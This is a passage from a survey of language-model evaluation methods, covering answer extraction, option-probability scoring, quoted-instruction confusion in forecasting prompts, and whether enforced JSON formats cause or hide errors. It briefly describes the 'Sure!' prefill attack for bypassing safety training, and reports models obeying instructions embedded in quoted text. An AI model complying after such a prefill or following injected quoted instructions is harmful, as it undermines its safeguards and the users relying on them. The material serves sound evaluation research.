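Elsewhere in the audit, scoring free text hid failures by itself. The SecEval benchmark limits replies to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The scorer searched those messages for answer letters, found a few that matched the answer key, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

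In another task, models had to name the type of weakness behind a software flaw. Gemma-4 produced a readable answer to only two of the 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's scorer leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so it reported 100% accuracy. A tester who had seen the valid-answer rate of 0.2% would have known at once that something was wrong.

### Errors in reading free text

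Answer extraction makes mistakes even with sensible settings. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four people read 1,000 replies from eight small models and record the answer each reply gave, or that it gave no valid answer. The researchers then measured how well automatic methods agreed with these judgments using Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

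When the prompt didn't request a format, agreement was 74.7 for letter probabilities, 90.7 for text patterns, and 95.8 for the better of two models trained for extraction. The human readers agreed with each other at 98.2. With a strict format request, all the automatic methods reached 94 or higher. Asking the model to reason first made extraction harder, and agreement fell to 84.3 for text patterns and 89.7 for the better extraction model.

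Text patterns tend to fail visibly, so a tester can at least count the misses. On a corrected version of MMLU, they found no answer in 5.5% of replies without a format request and 8.2% of replies with reasoning. More worryingly, extraction models can miss contradictions within a reply. In one example, a model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then answered "B. Africa". The human readers marked such replies as invalid. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 similar cases, and the better extraction model flagged 1.9% of them. For the rest, it recorded an ordinary answer letter with no sign of the contradiction.

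The extraction models also sometimes answered the question themselves, so the tested model got credit for their knowledge. On one set of grade-school science questions, the better extraction model returned a letter for up to 67.6% of replies that did not commit to any option, and 82.3% of those letters were correct.

These extraction models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger models do better. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. Human reviewers found GPT-5.4 right on 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases, but its errors included crediting answers that the tested model had never committed to.

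### The case for log-likelihood scoring

These problems are a reasonable argument for not reading the model's text at all. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* for their test of 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions. They compare the log-likelihood of each complete answer, such as "(0,0)" or "no stationary points", divided by its length. Like any option scoring, this requires no parsing or random sampling.

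They add that generated answers can depend too much on the order and wording of the options. This argument is weaker for letter scoring, which was the more order-sensitive method in the companion study by Wang and colleagues. It is stronger for a cloze format because, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out, order cannot matter if the model never sees the other options.

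There is some evidence that log-likelihood scores are more stable in other respects. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B that it was, for example, a woman or a migrant, and then gave it MMLU questions. Accuracy varied less across these descriptions when measured by log-likelihood (average standard deviation 0.013) than by generation (0.020). Less noise helps when comparing two versions of one model. But stability is weak evidence that a score is right, since a scoring method that never detects refusals will consistently report none.

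The best method also depends on what the tester wants to predict. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) used models to predict how individual people had answered surveys. On most datasets, generating an answer under restrictions gave the largest improvement over first-token probabilities, and open generation generally gave a smaller one. The model's own refusals and digressions mostly get in the way when the aim is to predict a person's choice from a list, but an overseer may care about them.

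Testers can also end up comparing models by different methods, because some models' probabilities are unavailable. Raimondi and colleagues could not get log-likelihoods from the closed models, so they asked those models to write an option number inside a tag and counted any invalid reply as wrong. The best closed model scored 90.9% and the best open one 89.4%. This 1.5-point difference is smaller than the median gap between scoring methods in the cybersecurity audit, so it is hard to know how much of it comes from the models rather than the scoring methods.

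### Similar averages with different answers

The audit's gaps are differences in average accuracy, which can be small even when the two methods disagree on many questions. In the first study by Wang and colleagues, one of the Mistral models scored 53.6% on MMLU from its text and 53.2% from first tokens, but the two methods disagreed on 10.2% of questions. The table shows one way this could happen over 1,000 questions. Its totals match the study, but the split between cells is invented.

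| | First token right | First token wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | 502 | 34 |
| **Text wrong** | 30 | 434 |

The text answer is right on 502 + 34 = 536 questions and the first token on 502 + 30 = 532. The averages differ by only 4 questions, but the methods disagree on all 34 + 30 = 64 questions that only one of them gets right. If they also give different wrong answers on 38 of the remaining 434 questions, the total is 34 + 30 + 38 = 102 mismatches, or 10.2% of the 1,000 questions.

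In general, let $b$ be the share of questions that only the text gets right, $c$ the share that only the first token gets right, and $d$ the share on which both are wrong in different ways. Then

$$\text{accuracy gap} = b - c, \qquad \text{mismatch rate} = b + c + d$$

The size of the accuracy gap is therefore only a lower limit on the mismatch rate. Gemma-4's gap of 40.9 points means the methods disagreed on at least 40.9% of the questions. Llama-3.3's accuracies were 84.8% and 85.1%, which are consistent with a mismatch rate anywhere from 0.3% to 30.1%.

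Finding the actual rate of disagreement requires both the option-scored answer and the written answer to every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) also collects paired answers, but from two forms of option scoring. For 18 models and 2,399 questions, it records whether the model's chosen option stays the same when the scorer compares labels instead of full answer strings.

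The mismatch rate also counts all disagreements the same way. Some of the 102 in the example might be slips between two plausible letters, and others might be refusals. Nor would the overall rate show whether most of them fell in one subject, as the Llama 2 refusals did in "moral scenarios". A tester who has stored the replies can sort the mismatches by subject and read them, which would take perhaps an hour for 102 short answers.

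## Can a scorer record an answer to a question the model is not answering?

A letter score and a written reply usually reflect answers to the same question, even when they disagree. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They asked models to forecast whether a reader would get a multiple-choice question right. Many of the models began by answering the question themselves, and the scorer treated the start of that reply as the forecast.

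### One reply to two instructions

In the main version of the task, a model reads a passage from a school reading test and writes a short note about it. The same model, seeing only the note, then answers a multiple-choice question on the passage. Finally, it forecasts how well readers who see only the note will do. The forecasting prompt contains the note and the full multiple-choice question, including its closing line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The question the model is meant to answer comes after that line: "Out of 100 such readers, how many answer correctly?" The permitted replies are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the scorer compares their probabilities at the start of the reply.

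In one example, the passage is about a Japanese woman's trip to the United States, and the note gives away the correct answer, A. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave these probabilities for its first token:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | almost 1 |
| Answer | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| D | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| After | 8.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 5.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| The | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| The five permitted numbers together | 5.4 × 10⁻¹² |

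The "5" is the first token of "50". The option mass, which is the total probability of the first tokens of the permitted numbers, is about one in 190 billion. Renormalization divides the probability of "5" (5.27 trillionths) by the option mass (5.36 trillionths). This gives 50 a score of 98%, which looks like a confident forecast.

When Guo and colleagues let the model write freely, it wrote "A" on one line and "50" on the next, following both instructions in the order they appear. In this example the rescaled score agrees with the forecast the model wrote, but that isn't typical. Over 240 passages, the scorer's top-ranked number for this model was 10 on 223, while the model most often wrote 50 (on 167).

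### Why the letter comes first

Since the note states the answer, the model might just be copying it. To check, Guo and colleagues gave 120 prompts to Qwen3-4B, half with notes that stated the answer and half with notes about an unrelated passage. The most likely first token was an answer letter on 118 of the 120 prompts, including 58 of the 60 with unrelated notes, and was never one of the permitted numbers.

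The cause was the quoted instruction. Deleting it cut the share of questions on which a letter came first from at least 95% to zero for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Deleting the list of choices but keeping the instruction still left a letter first on 67% to 89% of questions. But for Microsoft's Phi-3, the share fell from 98% to 50% without the instruction, and reached zero only when the choices were deleted too.

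The researchers also replaced the line with other instructions, such as one to translate the passage into French. According to a judge model, Qwen3-14B then translated the passage on 31 of 32 questions. Six of the seven models tested did so at least sometimes, treating a line inside a quotation as an instruction to them.

Low option mass can have more ordinary causes, though. The table gives the median option mass over 64 questions, all with the same note. In the last column, the prompt starts the reply with the answer stem "Out of 100 such readers, about".

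| Model | Option mass | Answer letter most likely | Option mass with stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 98% | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 95% | over 0.999 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | over 0.999 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.0006 | 98% | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% | 0.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.53 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 72% | 0.89 |

Falcon's most likely first token was never a letter, but its option mass was tiny. Its chat template (the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins) ends without a space, so the most likely first token was a space or a line break. When the researchers added the space, a permitted number ranked first on 63 of 64 questions. Mistral's template also lacked the space, and adding it cut the number of questions on which a letter ranked first from 30 to 1.

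Phi-3 has an extra problem because its tokenizer starts all five numbers with the same token, a space marker, so a scorer that uses only first tokens cannot distinguish 10 from 90. This kind of overlap can also produce a high but meaningless option mass. The prompt for G-Eval, a method in which a model rates summaries on a numerical scale, ends in "Coherence:" with no space after it. Adding a space to the front of each rating raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from about 0.00001 to 0.994, but the 0.994 was the probability of the space itself. Every rating began with that space, so every summary got the same first-token score.

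### What an answer stem repairs

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, had already measured how much a stem can help. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid answer letter on only 9.5% of questions without a stem and 99.3% with one. For Phi-4-14B, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

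In the forecasting task, the stem raised median option mass above one half for all nine models that Guo and colleagues scored with this prompt. To test whether it also improved the forecasts, they used two measures to compare the forecasts with what the reader did on 240 passages.

The first is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the forecast was higher for a randomly chosen passage the reader got right than for one it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, AUC was 0.493 without the stem, so the forecasts were no better than guessing at predicting which questions the reader would get right. With the stem it was 0.615 (95% interval 0.560 to 0.669), which is better than guessing but still weak.

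The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, an average of the five numbers weighted by their rescaled scores, and $y_i$ is 1 if the reader was right and 0 if not. A forecast of 0.7 adds 0.09 to the sum when the reader is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The stem cut the average Brier score from 0.475 to 0.254, a large improvement but still slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting each model's actual success rate, about 69% on average, would have scored 0.215, although nobody would know that rate in advance.

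The two measures can disagree because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every forecast would leave AUC unchanged, but the Brier score could get much worse. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) reports a similar gap among models that rated interviews for signs of depression. Two models had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80, but the first would have flagged 24 of every 100 people and the second 80.

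The forecasts that the models wrote in free text were no better at ranking. Their AUC averaged 0.536 over four models (the three Qwen models and Llama-3-8B), compared with 0.613 for the stem, largely because the written forecasts hardly varied. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. Free text does show that the model answered the quoted question first, but the forecast that follows is of little use.

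The wording of the stem hardly mattered. On the Qwen3 models, "Number:" did as well as the longer stem. A thorough rewrite of the prompt can also help. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write two new prompts from a description of the task, without telling it about the failure. Both prompts made clear that the letter instruction was for the readers, and with either one, an answer letter was no longer the usual first token on any of the eight models tested. A smaller change, putting markers around the quoted question and asking the model not to answer it, still left Qwen3-4B's option mass below one half on 43 of 64 questions, compared with 2 with the stem.

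A stem might raise the option mass by pushing the model past a refusal. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted the method from an attack on safety training, in which someone starts the model's reply with words such as "Sure!" so that it goes on to comply. A tester who measures option mass only with the stem can't tell whether the model would otherwise have refused, so it is worth recording the value without the stem as well.

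### A confidence score that reads the wrong word

The researchers wrote the forecasting prompt themselves, but they found a related failure in a software library that other people use. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced the library, which collects methods for estimating a model's confidence in its answers. One method, P(True), shows the model a question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true. According to *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true*, the prompt offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the log probability of the token "True".

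A model that follows this prompt may well start with "(A" instead of "True". Guo and colleagues tested the three Qwen3 models on 500 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and for each model "(A" or "(B" was the most likely token on at least 463 of them. On MMLU, where the quoted question includes its own instruction to reply with a letter, the models mostly answered the quoted question instead. For Qwen3-8B, a letter from A to D came first on 496 of 500 questions, and on 215 of those it was C or D, which cannot mean true or false.

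In another test, the researchers replaced the model's own answer with a wrong one. On 132 of the 500 questions, Qwen3-8B's most likely token was then the letter of the correct answer, C or D. The model had evidently worked out the right answer, but the scorer recorded the tiny probability left on "True".

A useful confidence score should be higher when the model's answer is right. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the library's score had an AUC of 0.503 on MMLU and 0.473 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the AUC was 0.185, so the score was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

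Two repairs raised the averages. Adding the stem "The possible answer is (" and comparing A with B gave 0.632 on MMLU and 0.868 on TriviaQA. Keeping the original position and rescaling "True" against "False" gave 0.660 and 0.860. On TriviaQA, both repairs beat all fourteen of the library's default methods that need only a single answer, the best of which reached 0.815.

### Why renormalizing helped one score and not the other

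The rescaling result is odd at first sight, because "True" and "False" together still had almost no probability. On TriviaQA, their median total was at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the three models. Splitting the library's score into two parts shows what went wrong. Let $M$ be the option mass of "True" and "False", and $R$ the renormalized score of "True". Then

$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log M + \log R$$

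Only $R$ compares true with false, while $M$ can vary greatly between questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $M$ is 10⁻¹² and $R$ is 0.9 on one question, and $M$ is 10⁻¹⁰ and $R$ is 0.2 on another. The library's score is higher for the second question because $P(\text{True})$ is about 22 times as large, even though the model gives "False" more probability than "True" on that question.

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, $M$ tended to be smaller when the model's answer was right (AUC 0.353). One plausible reason is that giving more probability to one letter leaves less for everything else. The model's top letter did tend to be more probable on questions it got right. $R$ alone had an AUC of 0.674, but adding $\log M$, as the library's score does, lowered the AUC to 0.423. Renormalizing removes $M$ and keeps $R$, but this doesn't always improve the score. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, $M$ tended to be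 larger for right answers, and removing it lowered AUC from 0.659 to 0.618.

The forecast's scorer had already rescaled the probabilities of the five numbers, so there was no such $M$ to remove. The proportions between those probabilities were no better than chance at ranking. It isn't clear why the leftover probabilities for "True" and "False" were informative while those for the five numbers were not.

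A low option mass doesn't prove that the score is useless. In the same study, the scorer for the reader's multiple-choice answers looked for letters with a leading space, which the model almost never wrote. In a test with Qwen3-4B, the median option mass was below 10⁻¹¹, but the scorer picked the same letter with and without the space on 96% of questions.

Weng and Huang (2026) report a similar case in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, where they asked models which of two statements matched a video. GLM-4.5V writes its letter inside a special answer box, so "A" and "B" together had less than 1% of the probability at the first token. Reading the probabilities inside the box raised their share to about 94%, but accuracy rose only from 61% to 63% on one set of statements and from 56% to 59% on another.

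### Having the design and being shown to fail

Guo and colleagues also searched public evaluation software for scorers that quote one task and then add a question about it. This design makes the failure possible, but counting the configurations that use it doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

- LM-Polygraph enables P(True) in 23 of its 30 configurations. The tests above show its score failing on several models, though not on all of them: for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the unrepaired score had an AUC of 0.839.
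- OpenCompass, a testing toolkit, has 131 configurations in which a model grades answers using a template of this kind. In 27 of them, the prompt quotes a lettered question and the software takes the first A or B in the grader's reply as its verdict, with A for correct and B for incorrect. A grader that answers the quoted question with "B" would therefore mark the candidate wrong.
- AlpacaEval, in which a model judges which of two replies is better, compares the probabilities of fixed verdicts in 12 of its 44 judge configurations. Of the 805 instructions it quotes, at least 14 ask for an answer in a fixed format of their own.

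The researchers ran OpenCompass's default MMLU grader with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 candidate answers, and it made only 23 errors (2.3%). They estimated that about 19 of these came from the quoted question, because its correct option had the same letter as the wrong verdict. To test this directly, they reordered the options. The grader gave the wrong verdict on 44 of 500 calls when the letters matched, and on 1 of 500 when the correct option was C or D. All 1,000 replies in the original run parsed as valid verdicts, so nothing in the output marked the wrong ones.

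The only evidence from AlpacaEval is that the design exists. When the researchers measured its option mass on seven small models, it was at least 0.94 for four of them. Two of the other three had the missing-space problem, which is unrelated to answering the wrong question.

### Six checks before trusting a score

*Scoring the Wrong Question* recommends six checks for anyone who scores a fixed set of options:

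1. Measure the option mass at the position being scored. A median below 0.5 means that on at least half the questions, most of the probability is on something else.
2. Look at the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. If the task is a forecast and the token is "A", the model may be answering the quoted question.
3. Let the model write from that position and read the result.
4. Check that the options start with different tokens when they follow the actual prompt.
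5. Inspect the last characters of the finished prompt for a missing space.
6. Try an answer stem, repeat the other checks, and test whether the score predicts what it should.

The first five need no answer key, and most of them take one run of the model per question. The sixth needs known outcomes, and it matters because high option mass doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In the paper, the Qwen3 models' option mass reached almost 1 with the stem, but their forecasts were still slightly worse than a constant 50%.

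The evidence comes mostly from small open models. The main comparison covers seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on 64 questions each. The problem also appeared in larger models. Qwen3-32B had a median option mass of 0.004 on the forecasting prompt, and on Qwen2.5-72B "True" and "False" together had about a millionth of the probability on MMLU. Even these larger models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The main tests were also run with the models' built-in reasoning turned off.

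The method also requires token probabilities, and some services return them for only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not include any of the answer options. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey answers, assigns equal probability to every option when none has a usable probability. This looks like an evenly divided opinion, even though the model may have been about to refuse.

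A tester can still do the third check on a hosted model that returns no probabilities. The reply "A", followed by "50" on the next line, reveals the problem if someone reads all of it. An extractor that searches for one of the five permitted numbers would record 50 and discard the A.

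## Does enforcing a valid format hide errors of reasoning?

A decoder can guarantee that the output is a valid JSON object with a number in the answer field, but not that the number is right. Critics of enforced formats claim that they cause errors, because a model reasons less well when it has to fit its work into JSON than when it writes ordinary prose. They also claim that formats hide errors the model would have made anyway, because a wrong answer in a valid object looks just like a right one.

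Hiding errors and causing errors are separate effects, and a format requirement can have either one alone. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 problems wrong in free text, and 10 of those replies are too garbled for a program to read. If a grammar turned those 10 replies into wrong answers in a valid format, accuracy would stay at 70%, but the program would have nothing to flag. If a format request instead made the model fail on 20 more problems, and it broke the format on each of them, accuracy would fall to 50%, but the program could flag all 20 new errors.

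### How the dispute began

*Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues, popularized the idea that formats cause errors. As Nguyen and colleagues summarize it, models did worse when they reasoned inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely. The makers of Outlines, a library for grammar-constrained decoding, replied that the constrained and unconstrained prompts were not comparable.

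In *Thinking Before Constraining* (January 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, largely the same team behind Nguyen and colleagues' October paper, re-examined the 2024 prompts and outputs. They found two task descriptions with instructions to pick one of "four choices" followed by seven letters, A to G. The format instructions were meant to stay the same across tasks but sometimes changed. Some of the solved examples for a puzzle about tracking swapped objects came from an unrelated task, with questions such as "The Norwegian man was boring." and the answer "race".

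Free text also had an advantage in one set-up, where a model reasoned in prose and a second model extracted its answer. On one task, joining the last letters of several names, the first model often put hyphens or spaces between the letters. The second model sometimes removed them, which turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The team also found the effect in newer models, though it varied a lot. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, SmolLM3-3B scored 46.7% when it had to reason inside enforced JSON and 83.0% when it reasoned in prose and then put only its answer into JSON. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 89.2% and 91.8%. On the last-letter task, Qwen3-8B did better when it reasoned inside the JSON.

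### Does the request or the decoder cause the loss?

To separate the two, a tester can compare free text with a format request alone, and then add the grammar without changing the prompt.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick did this in *The Format Tax* (2026) with six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered competition math problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles in free text and in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Each format had one field for reasoning and another for the answer, so the models could still work through the problem. A right answer earned credit even if the model broke the format.

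| | Valid format | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by 4.2 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect appeared with the request alone. Better decoders could therefore recover only a small part of the average loss.

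The averages don't reflect every model, though. On the math problems in JSON, three of the six models lost another 6 to 11 points when the decoder enforced the format. Qwen3-8B, for instance, lost 9.1 points when prompted for JSON and 15.6 when the decoder also enforced it.

They also hide many changes in individual answers. Among the answers that were right in free text, 24.1% became wrong when the format was requested and 25.9% when it was enforced. Overall accuracy fell much less, so many other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably chance, since the researchers sampled each answer only once, at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run.

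About a third of the original loss on the math problems came from scoring errors. The researchers first scored the answers with fixed rules, which rejected "10%" when the answer key had 10. When they used a model to judge the answers instead, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

The rest may be related to length. The formatted output was shorter than the free text in 71% of cases, and right answers turned wrong most often when the format changed the output's length the most. A model filling in a form may write out less of its reasoning. The link with length is only a correlation, but it fits with what happens when the models get to think first (discussed below).

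In their October paper, Nguyen and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and switched enforcement on and off. They tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters. On GSM8K, enforcing JSON raised accuracy from 0% to 86.7% for Gemma 2 9B, from 42.1% to 71.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 85.3% to 88.3% for Qwen3-4B. Average accuracy did not fall in any of their matched comparisons.

The choice of format still made a large difference in their tests. When the decoder enforced JSON for the whole response, Llama 3 8B correctly joined the last letters of four names 2.0% of the time. When the model reasoned in prose first and the decoder enforced JSON only for the answer, it was correct 71.0% of the time.

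Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on testing and running open models, comes to the opposite conclusion and blames the decoder. The evidence is three models on 200 GSM8K questions, with five runs each:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
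| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Requesting JSON helped two of the models slightly, but enforcing it hurt all three to some degree. Verma describes the middle result as noisy, so the evidence comes mostly from Llama.

In an earlier run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because its thinking mode was still on and its long reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer. Verma noticed the error because the model normally scores about 92% on this test. A similar error of 5 points would have been much easier to mistake for an effect of the format.

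### What could explain the conflict

| | Lee and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Verma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six open models, 3B to 32B, and four hosted ones | Ten open models, 1.7B to 27B | Three open models, 8B to 20B |
| Tasks | Competition math, science, logic, writing | Grade-school and competition math, joining letters | Grade-school math |
| Prompt | Same with and without enforcement | Same with and without enforcement | Not printed |
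| Room to reason | A field inside the format | A field inside the format, or prose before it | Not stated |
| Right answer in a broken format | Counts as right | Counts as wrong | Not stated |
| Effect of enforcement | −1.6 points on average | 0 to +86.7 points | −1.2, −4.4 and −25.3 points |

Most of the difference between Lee and colleagues' results and Nguyen and colleagues' results seems to come from scoring. Gemma 2 9B's 0% on GSM8K is weak evidence of poor arithmetic, because only 0.2% of its replies were in the exact format the scorer required. Enforcing the format made the replies readable to the scorer.

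A rough calculation shows how much the scoring rule can matter. When the format was only requested, Lee and colleagues' models were right 57.3% of the time and valid 55.7% of the time. With enforcement, they were right 55.7% of the time and valid 92.2% of the time. If correctness and validity were unrelated, the share of outputs that were both right and valid would rise from about 32% (0.573 × 0.557) to about 51% (0.557 × 0.922). A scorer that required a valid format would then have reported a gain of about 19 points from enforcement, whereas Lee and colleagues reported a loss of 1.6 points.

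Both rules are reasonable. The strict rule suits output that a program will read, because a correct answer that doesn't parse is useless to the program. But the lenient rule is better for testing whether a format damages reasoning, since the strict one counts formatting errors as reasoning errors. The two papers largely agree about reasoning, since Nguyen and colleagues also blame asking for the format more than enforcing it during decoding.

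In Verma's test, enforcing the format lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by 25.3 points, to 55.2%. Reddy and colleagues also ran this model on GSM8K, and enforcement raised its score by 4.1 points. It scored 76.8% when JSON was requested but not enforced, and 80.9% with an enforced JSON schema. The loss in Verma's test therefore can't be a fixed property of the model.

The most likely explanation is a difference in the schema or the prompt. Verma's schema probably allowed some reasoning, since Qwen3-8B could hardly have scored 93.9% without any. But Llama may have reasoned less effectively within it, for example by filling in the answer before the reasoning, if the schema allowed that order. The proof that masking cannot lower accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it treats the reasoning as fixed.

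Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, also found that the effect varies widely between models. The 21 models in this test only had to copy given details, such as the items in an order, into JSON. With constrained decoding, Hermes 4 405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0% correct on its first attempts, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 0% to 75%. There were only four test cases, each worth 25 points, so the exact figures don't mean much. Hermes reached 100% after up to three rounds of corrections, so someone who saw only the final outputs would not know that most of its first attempts were wrong.

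There is good evidence that formats can cause errors in small open models. On average, asking a model to reason inside a format seems to cause most of these errors. Enforcing the format usually adds few more, but it can add many for particular combinations of model and schema.

### Valid answers that are wrong

The evidence that formats hide errors is more consistent. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three very small models, of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic, logic and similar problems. Ray compared requesting JSON in the prompt with having the decoder enforce a schema that had only an answer field.

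| | Valid and right | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON requested | 12.0% | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| Answer-only schema enforced | 11.0% | 88.9% | about 0% |

The models failed to give a usable right answer 88% of the time when the format was only requested and 89% of the time when it was enforced. A parser would have caught 44% of the failures (38.5 / 88) without enforcement, but almost none with it.

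Enforcement also lowered overall accuracy. Counting answers in broken JSON, the models were right 19.7% of the time when the schema was only requested and 11.0% when it was enforced. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Most of the right answers to those problems had come in outputs that broke the schema, perhaps because the models worked through the problems outside it. However, one of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with enforcement because its JSON was so poor without it.

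In another test, Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule a meeting. The model had to output a tool call with details such as the date, time and duration. Every call was valid whether the format was requested or enforced, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% when it was requested to 48.0% when it was enforced. In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model returned a valid call for a 180-minute meeting, which a real calendar would have accepted.

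All 104 wrong calls under enforcement had the wrong duration, and in 102 of them it was the only mistake. The model only had to copy the number from the request, so this isn't really an error of reasoning. The failure is so uniform that it looks more like a problem with one field in one set-up than a general loss of ability. But it shows how little a validity check protects the user, since a dashboard that tracked only whether outputs were valid would have shown 100% in both conditions.

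Larger models also give nonsensical answers in a valid format. With an XML grammar, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on Lee and colleagues' math problems fell by 59 points. In one case it filled the answer field with "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," which was valid because the field accepted any text. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, and GPT-5.4-nano had no such trouble with enforced JSON. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.4-nano's training on structured output covered mainly JSON.

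### Why a high parse rate says little about understanding

When a decoder enforces the format, the parse rate mostly measures the decoder. Even a model that picked permitted tokens at random would produce valid output, except in runs that hit the length limit. A parse rate close to 100% is therefore not evidence that the model can do the task.

Nguyen and colleagues found extreme examples of valid but wrong outputs when they made the last-letter task harder by using eight names instead of four. With enforced JSON, Llama 3 8B's outputs parsed 100% of the time but were right only 1.8% of the time. SmolLM3-3B's outputs parsed 99.8% of the time and were never right.

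SmolLM3 can understand the task. On the four-name version, it scored 53.6% when it reasoned in prose before answering in JSON, but 0.2% when its whole response was in JSON. Enforcing the format did not cause the errors, since 97.6% of its eight-name outputs parsed without enforcement, and none of those were correct either. The parse rate was high with or without prose reasoning, so it did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

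Even when nothing enforces the format and the model has to follow the instruction by itself, the parse rate doesn't track accuracy very well. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3 7B followed the requested format 39.3% of the time but got 64.2% of answers right. Qwen3-8B followed it more often, 77.6% of the time, but got fewer answers right, 55.9%.

Tool calls can also be valid but wrong. Verma used a public benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing a schema left their accuracy at about 55%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. When no available function fitted the request, Mistral called one anyway 54% of the time.

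### When the decoder corrects the answer

A grammar can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the task is to join the last letters of the names Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy. The model correctly listed the letters as a, a, d and y, but then wrote its answer as "aaday". When the schema required exactly four letters, the output was "aady", which is correct.

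The constraint changes how the model generates its answer, rather than just correcting the answer afterwards. The extra letter was part of a longer token, so the decoder had to make the model choose different tokens, which it did with its own list of letters still in its context. Requiring four letters raised Llama 3 8B's score on this task from 53.6% to 71.0%, even though nearly all its outputs were already valid JSON.

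A constrained decoder can correct a model's slips without the corrections appearing in the output. *Thinking Before Constraining* compared a constrained decoder with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, at turning the same written reasoning into a final answer. On the last-letter task, the decoder was right and the larger model wrong on 5% to 12% of questions, depending on which model wrote the reasoning. The reverse happened on at most 1.3%. The paper attributes this partly to better extraction and partly to the decoder correcting slips such as stray spaces.

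Whether this counts as hiding an error depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone testing whether the model can find the letters may get a fairer answer from "aady". But someone who plans to use the model without the four-letter rule will overestimate how reliably it copies out its own results. The rule also gives the model the length of the right answer. If the model had overlooked one of the names and listed only three letters, the decoder would still have forced it to output a fourth.

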